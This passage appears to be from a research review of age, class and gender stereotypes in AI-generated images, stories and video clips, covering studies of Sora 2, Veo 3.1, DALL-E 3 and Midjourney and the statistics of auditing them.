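Adding a second person to a picture can change the result even without a sequence of events. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, tested gender in still images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. When they asked for one person in a stereotypically male job, about 35% of the figures were men, which made the model look as if it favored women for these jobs. When the prompt also asked for someone in a stereotypically female job, the share of men in the male jobs rose to about 75%.

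A user might try to avoid the problem by specifying that the grandson is the one struggling. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach in still images, using three versions of each scene. For example, the open version of one scene has a person playing a console game on a couch, and the other two make the player a teenager (the stereotype) or an elderly person (its opposite). The benchmark kept only scenes in which the open version already leaned towards the stereotype, so its figures are not general rates of bias. In the scenes with the strongest lean, the model Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite, and it drew the stereotype in 31% of the latter. Only 37 of the 1,831 scenes concern age, so this is mainly evidence about gender, occupation and race.

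The KAIST team published no separate image results for age or class. Such results would have been rough anyway, because each category had ten prompts in each language.

### Reasons, captions and happy endings

A sequence of images exposes more about a model than a single picture does, even if the model shows each group failing about equally often. A photo of two people with a phone needs no cause or outcome, but a four-panel comic has to show the attempt, the failure, somebody's reaction and some kind of ending, and the model makes up whatever the prompt omits.

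The clearest example concerns class. In one prompt, a truck driver and an optometrist agree to help raise money for their church. One is a great help, while the other mixes up dates and forgets tasks. When the still-image stories made the truck driver the unhelpful one, they showed confusion, struggle or incompetence. When they gave that role to the optometrist, they added an excuse, such as a busy schedule or a heavy workload. A tally of roles would count the optometrist stories as counter-biased. But those stories still present the optometrist as competent, so the tally would make the models look fairer than they are.

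Another prompt contrasts a blind person with a nurse, one of whom relies heavily on others. In the still-image stories, the blind person needed physical help with everyday tasks. When the dependent character was a female nurse, she appeared emotionally vulnerable or reliant on a man. Making the nurse dependent avoids the stereotype about disability but introduces one about women, which the prompt wasn't written to test.

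Text in comics can make a trait explicit. One comic mentioned mental illness in speech bubbles and narration. Generated photos signalled it with cues such as purple-dyed hair, and a storyboard used a close-up of drinks.

Some outputs included a moral against the stereotype they used. In a caption about diet, a person eats vegetables regardless of body shape. In another, a man lost out on a job "not only because of his facial tattoos", which implies that the tattoos were part of the reason. In a third story, an unfriendly Christian neighbour made up with a Buddhist one. The KAIST team suggests that safety training may produce these morals but did not test this.

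A kind ending doesn't change who is cast in each role or how they are dressed. In a hypothetical comic, a grandfather finally books a cab and the caption reads "It's never too late to learn", but he is still the one who couldn't use a phone in the first three panels. An annotator who looked only at the ending would miss that he had been shown failing.

### Why people did the labelling

The KAIST team tried to automate the labelling with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave it each image with a question about who did what and three possible answers, one of them "cannot be determined". Its answers matched the human labels for 69.5% of the commercial models' images and 92.7% of the open models' images. The higher figure is not evidence that Gemini labels well, because 93.6% of the open models' images were neutral and answering "cannot be determined" every time would have matched slightly more of the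 labels.

The automatic labels were wrong for three images in ten, and the error rate varied by format. Averaged over the commercial models and both languages, accuracy was about 67% for photos, 66% for storyboards and 76% for comics. Using these labels to compare photos with comics would have mixed differences in the pictures with differences in labelling accuracy, so the team used its own labels instead.

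Class seems especially hard for automated judges. Dai and colleagues asked twelve people and two vision-language models to rate how stereotyped a set of images was. For race, gender, occupation and age, both models' scores correlated with the human averages at 0.84. For the remaining categories, which included class and disability, the correlations fell to 0.51 and 0.60. Even for race, one model gave a zero to a picture of a resort worker driving a golf cart, which people rated 4.25 out of 5 for stereotyping. People also agreed with each other less about class than about gender, so using human raters instead of models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

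Two-person scenes are harder to label because the labeller must also keep track of who is who. Wan and Chang tried a question-answering model on their two-person scenes, and its gender labels showed almost no agreement with those of human annotators. That was an older model, but Luo and colleagues still describe their own automatic labelling as approximate for ambiguous scenes and scenes with several people.

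In the KAIST study, one author labelled each still image. The team settled on this after checking agreement on 390 images and finding a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is very high for a judgement of this kind, but the annotators had designed the study, so they knew which answer counted as biased.

### The clips from Veo 3.1 and Sora 2

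For video, the team reused the truck driver and blind person scenarios and added a job interview, in which a creative design agency interviews a 50-year-old and a 22-year-old and hires the one who seems to have more new ideas. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro each made four clips per scenario, two with the note about word order and two without it. The order of the two people was swapped within each pair.

| Scenario | Stereotype under test | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro |
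|---|---|---|---|
| 50-year-old and 22-year-old | The younger person is more creative | 4 biased | 3 biased, 1 counter-biased |
| Truck driver and optometrist | The truck driver is incompetent | 4 biased | 2 biased, 2 counter-biased |
| Blind person and nurse | The blind person relies on others | 4 counter-biased | 1 biased, 3 counter-biased |
| All clips | | 8 of 12 biased | 6 of 12 biased |

None of the 24 clips was neutral. A language model can answer "unknown", but a video about a hiring decision almost has to show somebody being hired, so it makes sense to compare the results with an even split over repeated attempts.

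Swapping the order in which the two people were mentioned never changed Veo's result. It changed Sora's in four of six pairs, and each time the roles followed the order of mention. Without the note, this happened in all three scenarios. Sora treated "one" as the first person and "the other" as the second. Most people would read the sentence that way, regardless of any stereotype about truck drivers.

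Jin and colleagues' scoring rule gives Sora a bias score of zero, because one of its six pairs is biased, one is counter-biased and four are neutral. It gives Veo a score of 0.33, because four of its six pairs are biased and two are counter-biased. The simple totals of eight and six make the models look more alike than they are.

The verdicts cover only who played which part, but the clips also repeated visual cues from the still images. The truck driver looked unkempt, in a rumpled checked shirt and a baseball cap, while the optometrist had glasses and a white suit. The creative young candidate dressed informally and expressively. A clip that cast the truck driver as the competent one would still count as counter-biased in the table, even if he wore the same rumpled shirt and cap.

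Veo also added canned laughter after the truck driver failed at his task, which cues the viewer to laugh at him. An audit that analyses only frames, such as the Video Embedding Association Test, can't detect this. There is no Veo clip in which the optometrist fails, so it is unclear whether Veo adds laughter to truck drivers' failures in particular or to any scene of comic failure. A prompt that names the optometrist as the incompetent one would help to settle this.

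The nurse was more dependent than the blind person in seven of the eight clips, which runs against the stereotype. The team still saw a difference in the kind of help each needed. The nurse relied on a supervisor at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee, cooking or walking down the street. The evidence for this difference is weak because the blind person was the more dependent one in only one clip.

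### How far twelve clips can go

Eight biased clips out of twelve is 67%, but a sample this small is compatible with a wide range of true rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the textbook confidence interval is usually too narrow for small tests of AI models. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

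Here p is the observed share, n is the number of clips and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 8/12 and n = 12, the interval for Veo runs from 39% to 86%, which includes 50%. A model that assigned roles at random would produce eight or more biased clips out of twelve about one time in five.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula treats the twelve clips as independent tests. They come from three scenarios with four near-repeats each, and Veo's four repeats agreed in every scenario. By the effective-sample formula used for Kapwing's crowds, the twelve clips carry as much information about Veo's general rate as 12 / (1 + 3 × 1) = 3 independent clips. Two biased scenarios out of three give a Wilson interval of 21% to 94%. That calculation still assumes the scenarios were drawn at random from all possible ones, but the team picked these three for its case studies.

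All four clips agreed in each of the three scenarios, which would happen only about once in 512 attempts if Veo 3.1 had assigned roles at random. The model therefore seems to have had a stable default for each scene. Two of the defaults matched a stereotype and one contradicted it. The labels are less certain than this arithmetic implies, because the team gives no agreement figure for the videos.

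The scenarios also limit what the clips can show about old age and poverty. The 50-year-old in the interview clips isn't elderly; Luo and colleagues, for instance, class people from 31 to 60 as middle-aged. These clips are evidence about an older worker competing for a creative job, and the models might depict a pensioner differently. The truck driver's occupation is the only sign of low socioeconomic status, and a driver may earn a decent wage and own his home. The prompt about a grandfather with the Uber app would have tested old age more directly, but the team used it only for still images.

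## How a video model shows distress

The Sora 2 study by Flathers and colleagues appears to be the only published study that has recorded, clip by clip, how a video model portrays a person in distress. It covered 50 clips from the consumer app and 50 from the API. The single word "Depression" produced two typical stories. In a clip from the app, a figure sits in a dark room under its own storm cloud while debris labelled "fatigue" and "hopelessness" floats past. About six seconds in, the mood lifts and the figure turns towards a bright window. By the ninth second, the figure is outdoors in the sun, smiling. In a clip from the API, a figure in a grey hoodie sits on a bed in a dim room, hands clasped and eyes down, and barely moves for twelve seconds.

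Some figures changed slightly between the March 2026 preprint and the September journal article, such as the share of clips with a downward gaze, which fell from 96% to 93%. The main results below come from the journal article.

### What one word can reveal

OpenAI's *Crafting a successful video prompt* warns that Sora makes up whatever a prompt omits, including a character's look and age. All 100 clips the model generated from the single word "Depression" showed emotional distress, and none showed the word's other meanings.

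Saladie, Llorente and colleagues (2026) used the same one-word prompt for still images in *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, and caution that it may push a model towards the stereotypes most common in its training data. A more detailed prompt, such as three sentences about the user's own bad winter, might have produced something quite different. The Sora 2 clips are therefore good evidence of a default depiction but weak evidence of what most Sora users saw.

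Two of the researchers watched every clip three times, first straight through, then pausing to log details second by second, and finally to check. They recorded the direction of the story, the settings, the objects, who the figures appeared to be, and how those figures sat, looked and moved. The codebook required them to log what they could see, so "person lying in bed" was acceptable but "person who is exhausted" usually wasn't.

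Both coders labelled all 100 clips, but they did not settle their disagreements. The published results use one coder's labels, and the other's serve only to measure agreement. Some of the headline numbers would change if the second coder's labels were used. For example, the main coder noted a downward gaze in 93 clips, while the second coder noted it in 79.

### Bedrooms, rain and lowered eyes

The bedroom was the most common setting, and 94 of the 100 clips showed someone sitting. The most frequent objects were hoodies (194 tags), windows (148), beds (114) and rain (83).

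The hoodie count is imprecise. Coders tagged an object again each time it reappeared, so the 194 tags do not represent 194 separate garments. Flathers and colleagues also grouped sweaters, T-shirts and ordinary shirts with hoodies when they merged the two coders' vocabularies. Agreement on whether a clip contained the item was low for hoodies (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29), rain (0.23) and windows (0.47). Flathers and colleagues attribute this mainly to the first coder logging common things more thoroughly. That is plausible, because the two coders agreed closely on distinctive objects such as mugs (0.93).

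The figures were alone in the frame in 360 of the clips' 367 "figure states", or 98%. A figure state is a stretch of a clip in which someone's posture, expression and company stay the same, so a woman who sits, stands up and then walks outside counts three times. The 88% reported for people in their twenties is also a share of states, so it gives extra weight to figures who move around.

Human picture editors make similar choices. Saladie and colleagues searched three Spanish newspapers for "depresión" and took the ten most recent images from each. Only one of the 30 showed two people interacting. They also generated 30 still images in 2023 with models that are now old, and 18 showed a seated person looking down, holding their head or hugging their knees. Flathers and colleagues trace the withdrawn figure in a dim interior back to Renaissance images of melancholy. They connect the clips'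 spoken lines about heaviness and drowning to metaphors people have long used for depression.

Sora 2's solitary figures therefore seem to repeat an existing convention of newspaper pictures. They are still a stereotype, because many people with depression go to work, collect children from school and eat with their families.

### What the coders could agree on

The study also tested whether two people can read age, ethnicity and class from a generated figure. The formula for kappa is:

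κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The preprint's appendix gives κ and p_o, and rearranging the formula gives p_e:

| Trait | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | κ | Used in the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | – | 1.00 | Yes |
| Age | 89% | 82% | 0.38 | Yes |
| Ethnicity | 68% | 32% | 0.53 | No |
| Class | 56% | 45% | 0.20 | No |

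The class result is the most useful one for anyone planning an audit of poverty. Two coders from the same team, using a shared codebook and looking at the same bedrooms, rated class as low, middle, high or "unclear" based on clothes, grooming and the room. They agreed on 56% of their judgments, compared with 45% expected by chance. Flathers and colleagues dropped class from the analysis, along with ethnicity and facial expression (0.49). They attributed the difficulty with ethnicity to the many figures whose appearance was mixed or ambiguous.

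They kept age even though its kappa was lower than those of two traits they dropped, which is defensible because nearly every figure looks about 25. Two coders who wrote "20–30" without watching would agree most of the time, so kappa, which discounts chance agreement, can be low even when coders usually agree. The clips can't support distinctions as fine as 28 versus 33, but they do support the conclusion that old people were missing. The codebook offered "60+", yet the appendix's list of the age labels in use stops at 50–60, which suggests that neither coder used it.

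### How the app changed the story

In 39 of the 50 app clips (78%), the story moved towards hope or relief. Only 7 of the 50 API clips (14%) did the same. The Wilson intervals run from 65% to 87% for the app and from 7% to 26% for the API, so chance is not a serious explanation. Other measures differed too:

| Measure | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that move towards recovery | 78% | 14% |
| Change in brightness per second (scale of 0 to 255) | +2.90 | −0.18 |
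| Movement (pixels per frame) | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Cuts per clip | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Clips in which someone stands | 66% | 12% |
| Tone of the spoken words (−1 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The coders knew which clips came from the app, and this may have influenced what they saw as recovery. They also disagreed about roughly 15 of the 100 clips. But the app had 32 more recovery stories than the API, and the gap would still be about 17 if the second coder's verdict on every disputed clip had narrowed it. Software measured the brightness of the clips, so those figures don't depend on the coders. A typical app clip started dark and gained about 29 points over ten seconds.

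Some of the study's other evidence for recovery is partly circular. Of the 46 recovery clips, 32 showed beds before the turning point and one did after it. Rain fell from 23 clips to one, and sunlight rose from three to 17. But the codebook listed brighter light, standing up and going outdoors as signs of recovery, so coders would naturally place the turning point where the sun came out. The counts therefore describe what recovery looks like in Sora's clips but add little evidence that it took place.

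Speech is the exception to the pattern, since the app's extra hope was in the pictures and not in the spoken words. The tone of the speech was mildly positive in both the API and app clips, with no significant difference. Words from a list of hopeful terms, such as "relief", "peace" and "healing", appeared roughly eight times across the API clips and once across the app clips.

Flathers and colleagues could not establish which part of the app caused this, but safety policy may have been responsible. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists "content glorifying depression" among the things the company may remove from the app's social feed. But removal from the feed affects who sees a finished clip, and the researchers collected clips straight from their own account. The rule could explain the endings only if OpenAI also applied it before a clip was finished.

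A filter that blocked bleak clips is also an unlikely cause. If the underlying model produced 14 recovery stories in every 100 clips, a filter would have to block about 95% of the others to raise the recovery share to 78%. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests, the filters let through 94.6% of harmless material in the self-harm category.

Prompt rewriting is therefore the most likely explanation, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. The rewriting may have had nothing to do with mental health. If the app expanded every short prompt into several shots, "Depression" would need a second and third scene, and relief is an easy way to make the last scene differ from the first. A control prompt with no emotional content, such as "Bicycle", could have shown whether the rewriting was specific to mental health. If the bicycle clips also had about three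 cuts, the app was adding shots regardless of subject. Researchers would now have to run this test on another product.

Some image tools also rewrite or refuse prompts. *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* used DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT and had to add an instruction not to modify the prompt. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* found that DALL-E 3 refused a prompt for a person with a severe mental illness, while Midjourney refused no prompts.

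As with gender, auditors would have concluded that Sora 2 depicts depression either as static or as passing in ten seconds, depending on which route they tested.

### Whether a hopeful ending helps

There is a reasonable case for the endings. People search for material about depression when they feel low, and a feed that shows them clip after clip of motionless figures in dark rooms might deepen that mood. OpenAI also applied its rules for under-18s to the app's public feed, which is a reason to be careful with bleak material.

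People with depression have expressed some support for hopeful images. In Spain, Saladie and colleagues surveyed 390 people diagnosed with depression and 402 young adults with no mental health diagnosis. Respondents chose from five suggestions for improving pictures of depression. Among those with depression, 223 (57%) wanted pictures to show that help is available, including therapy and support. The preference was mild, since the five suggestions averaged 51% support.

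The first objection to these clips is that a sunrise at the ninth second implies that depression lifts quickly and by itself. Flathers and colleagues warn that such clips may shape how long patients expect recovery to take. A viewer who has been ill for three years may conclude that she is doing something wrong. The researchers connect the pattern to the sociologist Arthur Frank's "restitution narrative", in which illness is a temporary interruption and health returns at the end.

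Cheerful images can also belittle the people they show. In *Biased AI generated images of mental illness*, a study of still images, a request for a realistic picture of an "ECT session" (electroconvulsive therapy, a hospital treatment for severe depression) returned a cartoon of a woman surrounded by butterflies and flowers. A request for a resuscitation scene produced a more accurate picture. The paper links the cartoon to the prejudice that people with severe mental illness are childlike.

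The strongest objection, however, seems to be that the hopeful endings leave out help from other people. Only seven of the 367 figure states included a second person, so nearly all the recoveries in Sora's clips happened to somebody alone. Survey respondents who wanted hope asked for therapy, support and company, but in the clips the figure looks up, the rain stops and birds appear. The survey's most popular suggestion, chosen by 63% of respondents with depression, was to recognise that no single image can represent an illness with many degrees. The app gives 78% of its clips the same ending and the API leaves 86% of its figures stuck, so both do poorly by that standard.

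Nobody has measured how either kind of clip affects viewers. Flathers and colleagues ran no tests on people, and the Spanish survey asked for opinions on still pictures. It is also unclear how well the app protected its users in other ways. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, a campaign group's investigation, reports 22 harmful videos from teenage accounts, some of which explicitly suggested self-harm. A product that shows a sunrise for the word "Depression" can therefore still let through much worse videos. The investigators were looking for failures, so the number doesn't indicate how common they were.

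### Distress in old age

Young people are among the groups most affected by depression, but Sora 2's clips of it showed no older people. Users would have to ask for a clip about depression in later life, and no published study appears to have tested what a video model produces from such a prompt.

Evidence from still images suggests that the kind of person a model shows in distress may depend on the word in the prompt. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared neutral and emotional faces from eight image models, with 8,000 faces for each emotion. Asking for a sad face rather than a neutral one raised the share of men from 58% to 74%. It also raised the share in the second-oldest of five age bands from about 8% to 20%, although the oldest band stayed at around 1%. By contrast, "Depression" in Sora 2 produced people in their twenties. These results don't contradict each other, because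 they come from different models and media, and sadness is a passing emotion rather than an illness. But they are a reason not to assume one default age for all forms of distress.

There is even less evidence on other kinds of distress. No published study appears to have measured how video models portray loneliness, dementia, homelessness or grief. *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's* examined still images, not video, and found those of dementia gloomier than the control images. Sun and colleagues used the "grief" clips they made with Sora only as a reference set, and nobody recorded who was grieving in them.

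*EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) covers twelve text-to-video models, more than any of these studies. It prompts each model to show particular emotions and checks whether the clip shows the right emotion, at the right strength, through the right visual and audio cues. It treats these as separate skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the clips, and the researchers compared its scores with human judgments. The benchmark evaluates how well a model expresses sadness, so a model could score highly even if every sad person it generated were 25 years old.

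A direct test would need only two prompts, "Depression in a woman of 25" and "Depression in a woman of 75", with 50 clips of each generated through the same route. It would compare how many clips end hopefully and what happens in those endings. If the younger woman walked out into the sun by herself and the older one waited for a relative to open the curtains, both clips would count as recoveries, but the second would still be benevolent ageism.

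## Old age and poverty in generated images and stories

Researchers have studied old age in generated still images and stories far more than in generated video. This work suggests what to look for in video, because video models learn from similar material and often receive prompts rewritten by a language model. Some findings transfer better than others.

In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti borrow the term "visual ageism" from the media researchers Eugène Loos and Loredana Ivan, who use it for showing older people too rarely or with prejudice. In *Latet anguis in herba*, Linares-Lanzman and Rosales (2024) proposed the term "generative ageism" for age stereotypes, often combined with gender and race stereotypes, that AI tools reproduce and reinforce in text, images or video.

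Stereotypes of old age and poverty each include several patterns that need separate evidence. In the case of old age, one pattern is that older people appear only if the user asks for them. Another is that those who do appear look weak, tired or dependent. A third is praise that treats ordinary competence in an old person as remarkable, which is easy to miss because it sounds like a compliment.

### Absence from everyday scenes

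De Ninno and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, which generated pictures with DALL-E 3, for realistic images of 36 everyday activities, such as mopping the floor or waiting for the bus. The prompts were in Italian and did not indicate age or gender. The team ran each prompt in three kinds of conversation, which produced 108 images containing 156 characters. They classified 140 characters as young, 14 as older men and two as older women, neither of whom was the main character of an image.

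Even 16 is a generous count, because most of the older men looked as if they were in their forties or fifties. One clear exception, a man in his sixties or seventies, appeared for a prompt about having Alexa read the newspaper aloud. However, the activities in the prompts, such as investing in cryptocurrency and learning a language on Duolingo, favoured youth, and the team deliberately mentioned technology in every prompt so that stereotypes would appear more easily. The results therefore apply better to images of people using devices and services than to images of daily life in general.

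De Ninno and colleagues' counts don't show an extra penalty for being both old and female, although the researchers see the missing older women as a case of double discrimination. Only 30 of the 156 characters were women, and two of those (7%) were older, compared with 14 of the 123 men (11%). Six women were main characters, none of them older. Even if the model had made them old as often as the male main characters, there would have been about a 60% chance that none would be older. The shortage of women and the shortage of older people are enough to explain the result. A developer who corrected only the gender balance would mostly get more young women.

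*Age does matter* (Linares-Lanzman, Carbonell Mateo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the default age, used 1,456 photorealistic images made with Midjourney 6.1 between December 2024 and January 2025. The prompts paired each of 91 everyday activities with "person" and with "older person", and Midjourney generated eight images per prompt. LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, estimated the ages. The table groups the estimates for "person" into wider bands (each column adds up to 101% because of rounding).

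| Age | People in the "person" images | World's adults |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 85% | 41% |
| 35–44 | 9% | 18% |
| 45–64 | 2% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 5% | 14% |

Middle-aged people are even more underrepresented than old people. Compared with the world's adults, the images contain about a third of the expected share of people over 65 but only a fourteenth of the expected share of people aged 45 to 64, so representation doesn't decline steadily with age.

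The labelling may be partly responsible. LLaVA labelled nobody in the "older person" images as under 65, so it may label any visibly aged face as 65 or over. But the 594 stories written by three language models have the same gap, and Sojib and colleagues used a different model to estimate the ages. In the stories "for a person", the median age of the main character was 30. Only 6% of the characters were aged 40 to 59, and 8% (15 of 198) were 60 or over, all of them in Gemini's stories. Most of these ages are estimates because only 24% of the stories stated an age, but the median in that 24% was also 30.

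Absence is the safest of these findings to apply to video, because Potter and colleagues found it in all seven video models they audited. No one has yet tested whether video models also leave out middle age.

### Who gets to look old

The models also differ in whom they allow to age. Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, looked for wrinkles and grey hair in 602 images of people at work, which they made with DALL-E 3 and Ideogram in spring 2024. Only four of the 192 women had grey hair, compared with 88 of the 410 men. The overall figures for wrinkles or grey hair understate the difference:

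| Tool | Women with signs of ageing | Men with signs of ageing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 19.0% | 44.9% | 25.9 points |
| DALL-E 3 | 2.6% | 22.1% | 19.5 points |
| Both together | 15.6% | 29.8% | 14.2 points |

The combined gap is smaller than the gap in either tool because the tools produced different mixes of men and women. Ideogram, which produced more ageing faces, accounted for 153 of the 192 women, while DALL-E 3 accounted for 272 of the 410 men. The DALL-E 3 figure for women is uncertain because it is based on one woman out of 39.

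Generated images can also link age with authority. When Leppälampi and colleagues asked for images of professors in various fields, 67 of the 86 images showed grey hair and 72 showed men. The greying professors look experienced, so models don't always link age with decline, but the people shown in this flattering way were mostly men. A greying professor may be only 50, so the study measures signs of ageing rather than how many people look old.

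The Midjourney images show a similar imbalance. LLaVA labelled 67% of the people in the "older person" images as men, although women make up 56% of the world's over-65s. It labelled nobody in the 728 "older person" images as Black, compared with 9% of the people in the "person" images. It labelled about a third of the people in each set as "other", which may include some older Black people.

The exact shares differ between the two studies. In August 2024, Linares-Lanzman and Rosales used Midjourney and the same labelling model on a similar set of prompts, and the model labelled 90% of the older people as white, compared with 51% in the later study. Both studies found that older people were more often white than people in general, and this finding is more reliable than either percentage.

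Nobody seems to have tested combinations of age and gender in video. Potter and colleagues scored the two traits separately, so their results can't show whether a model that leaves out old people leaves out old women most of all. An audit would have to record both traits for each figure and then compare older women, older men, younger women and younger men.

### Frailty, glasses and dim rooms

A frequently repeated contrast comes from the August 2024 study, for which Linares-Lanzman and Rosales generated 808 images. Older people tended to be seated and to look tired or frustrated, and some seemed to have trouble moving. Younger people stood in lighter rooms and looked serious but unworried. The researchers judged this by eye and gave no counts. Their main illustration is a set of portraits of people in their own rooms, a setting that may produce more seated figures than a prompt about shopping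 would.

In their follow-up, they measured emotion in the images, but two of their automatic methods gave conflicting results. LLaVA detected positive emotion in 25% of the "older person" images and 46% of the "person" images. But when the team captioned the same images with Midjourney's own tool, "smiling" appeared 134 times for the "older person" images and 76 times for the "person" images, and "happy" appeared 81 and 39 times, respectively.

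Both tools could be biased. LLaVA may label a lined face as neutral even when the person is smiling slightly. The captioning tool may be more likely to mention a smile when the face is old, just as people often write "a smiling old lady" but seldom "a smiling thirty-year-old". Human coders would need to check the faces to establish whether Midjourney depicts older people as less cheerful.

The captions mentioned glasses 272 times for older people and 123 times for the others, and sweaters 130 times against 46. Linares-Lanzman and colleagues interpret the warm clothes as a sign of vulnerability and the glasses as a sign of decline. Glasses are weak evidence of stereotyping, since many older people wear them. The difference in mentions of hairstyles is harder to justify, since older people have hairstyles too. The captions mentioned them 65 times for the "person" images and five times for the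 "older person" images. They described people as attractive or beautiful ten times, but never for the "older person" images.

The "older person" images were also about 11% dimmer, according to LLaVA. Researchers could check this in video by measuring brightness from the pixels, as Flathers and colleagues did for Sora 2. The prompt wording probably made all these differences smaller. The team chose "older person" because it gave the least stereotyped results, and avoided "elderly" because it is associated with frailty. A user who types "an elderly woman" into a video app may therefore get a frailer figure than these images suggest.

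Prompts about illness produce the bleakest images, but they test a narrower question than prompts about old age in general. Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and visual discourse*, generated 171 images from the single word "dementia" with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. Most showed older, light-skinned people, and the images repeated familiar themes of brain disease, loss and "living death". Up to 9% of people diagnosed with dementia develop symptoms before 65, so a few younger faces would have been accurate. De Ninno and colleagues also cite work by Byrne and colleagues (2024) in which pictures of aged-care nurses showed older people as frail and declining.

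These images can show that a model depicts people with dementia as old and frail, but not that it depicts older people in general as frail, since most older people neither have dementia nor live in a care home.

The dementia study also interprets gaze and camera angle as ways of keeping the viewer at a distance. This is risky for a single image, because a figure may look away from the viewer by accident of the settings. In *‘No fragrance of life, no essence of humanity’* (2026), the same researchers generated a frog three times from the same random starting point, changing only the number of denoising steps, and the frog ended up at a different angle. A pattern across 171 images is better evidence, particularly since the team used 19 different sampling methods.

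Old age sometimes appears in generated images as a sign that a person is unpleasant. *Draw an Ugly Person* (Kwon, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini with prompts for "an arrogant person" and for the same person "within the context of ugliness". Each request produced 16 images. With the added phrase, the number of young adults fell from 11 to 3 and the number of seniors rose from 1 to 5. The most common age group became older for ten of the 13 negative words tested, while opposites such as "kind" and "gentle" produced almost only young adults. Sixteen images per request is a small sample, but the method is good because the two prompts differ by a single phrase, and it would work equally well for video. The association is closer to hostile ageism than to benevolent ageism, and a user could trigger it by asking for an unpleasant neighbour without mentioning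 age.

### Help and control in written stories

Sojib and colleagues found that older main characters had a helper about as often as younger ones (63% compared with roughly 60%). In about 55% of the stories "for an older adult", whose main characters had a median age of 72, a younger character gave substantial help. About 30% of younger main characters got help from someone older, and about another 30% got it from someone their own age.

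The stories therefore differ mainly in who helps. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because nearly every adult a 72-year-old meets is younger than she is. More strikingly, although the older characters have grandchildren and daughters who can fix things, friends of the same age helped in only 8% of the older-adult stories, and in none of GPT-5's.

Older main characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results for each model explain why it should not be treated as a general finding:

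| Model | Younger character solves it | Older character solves it | Younger character helped by someone older | Older character helped by someone younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 58% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 33% | 19% | 50% |
| All three | 57% | 46% | 30% | 55% |

Almost all of the gap in problem-solving comes from Llama, the oldest of the three models, but the gap in help across generations appears in all three. GPT-5's older characters received the most help and still solved their problems about as often as its younger ones, so getting help did not make them passive.

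In stories "for a person", the main characters were mostly around 30 and solved the problem 68% of the time, compared with 57% in stories "for a younger adult". The difference appeared in all three models, which fits the idea that naming an age group in the request leads the models to write a story with a lesson and a character who teaches it.

In some of Gemini's stories about automated systems, help for older people became control. In one, a daughter renovates her father's longtime home and explains, "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, a smart refrigerator announces that it has locked the protein drawer to protect its owner. These are clear cases of benevolent ageism, but Sojib and colleagues found them by close reading and don't say how common they were. The topic of automated systems also lends itself to plots about losing control.

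In *We No Longer Recognized Her as a Human Being* (2025), Putland, Chikodzore-Paterson and Brookes analysed 52 descriptions of men and women with dementia from Sudowrite, an AI tool for fiction writers. Wives and daughters did the caring, not husbands or sons. In one description, a woman's odour had "no essence of humanity". The tool's "describe" function covers all five senses, so it was bound to mention smell, which video can't reproduce. But video can show a daughter caring for a parent, and coders could easily count how often it does.

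### Praise for ordinary competence

Some stories admire older people for exceeding low expectations. The 594-story study takes its title from the sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change", which appears in a story about career growth. In another story, an older woman learns to give presentations "without apologizing for her age". A third contrasts a man's innovation award with the retirement plaque people might have expected him to receive.

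One way to check such praise for stereotypes is to change the age. "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change" makes little sense if Margaret is 34, because nobody expects a 34-year-old to have lost interest in her career. A story can reasonably mention age when an achievement is unusual in later life, such as a first marathon at 80, but wanting a new job is not that unusual.

Other stories don't fit this pattern. In one, an automated logistics system fails and an older worker named Arthur proposes an alternative: "The sensors are down, but the roads aren't." Nobody is surprised that he is competent. His skill still comes from long experience, though, while a younger character in a similar setting learns about automation out of curiosity. Sojib and colleagues don't count either kind of story, so it is unclear which is more common. Of Gemini's 66 older characters, 64 were called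 Arthur.

A video with sound can convey this sort of praise, which a still image can hardly do without a caption. For example, a clip might show a woman of 75 sending an email while her family gasps, claps and hugs her. An auditor could change the woman's age in the prompt to 35 and compare how often anyone applauds.

### How a story pattern could reach a clip

Prompt rewriting could add a helper as well as an age. For example, "A pensioner does his online banking" might become "Arthur, 74, squints at a laptop while his granddaughter leans over and points to the right button". An auditor who sent the original prompt straight to the video model would miss these additions.

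Clip length affects how far the story findings apply to video. A four-second clip doesn't need the problem and solution that a 500-word story does. The default age of about 30 should transfer most easily, because even a short rewritten prompt tends to describe a person. Helpers are more likely in 15-second clips, or when a user asks a language model for a full script. The figures on who solves the problem are the least useful for video because they differ so much between language models.

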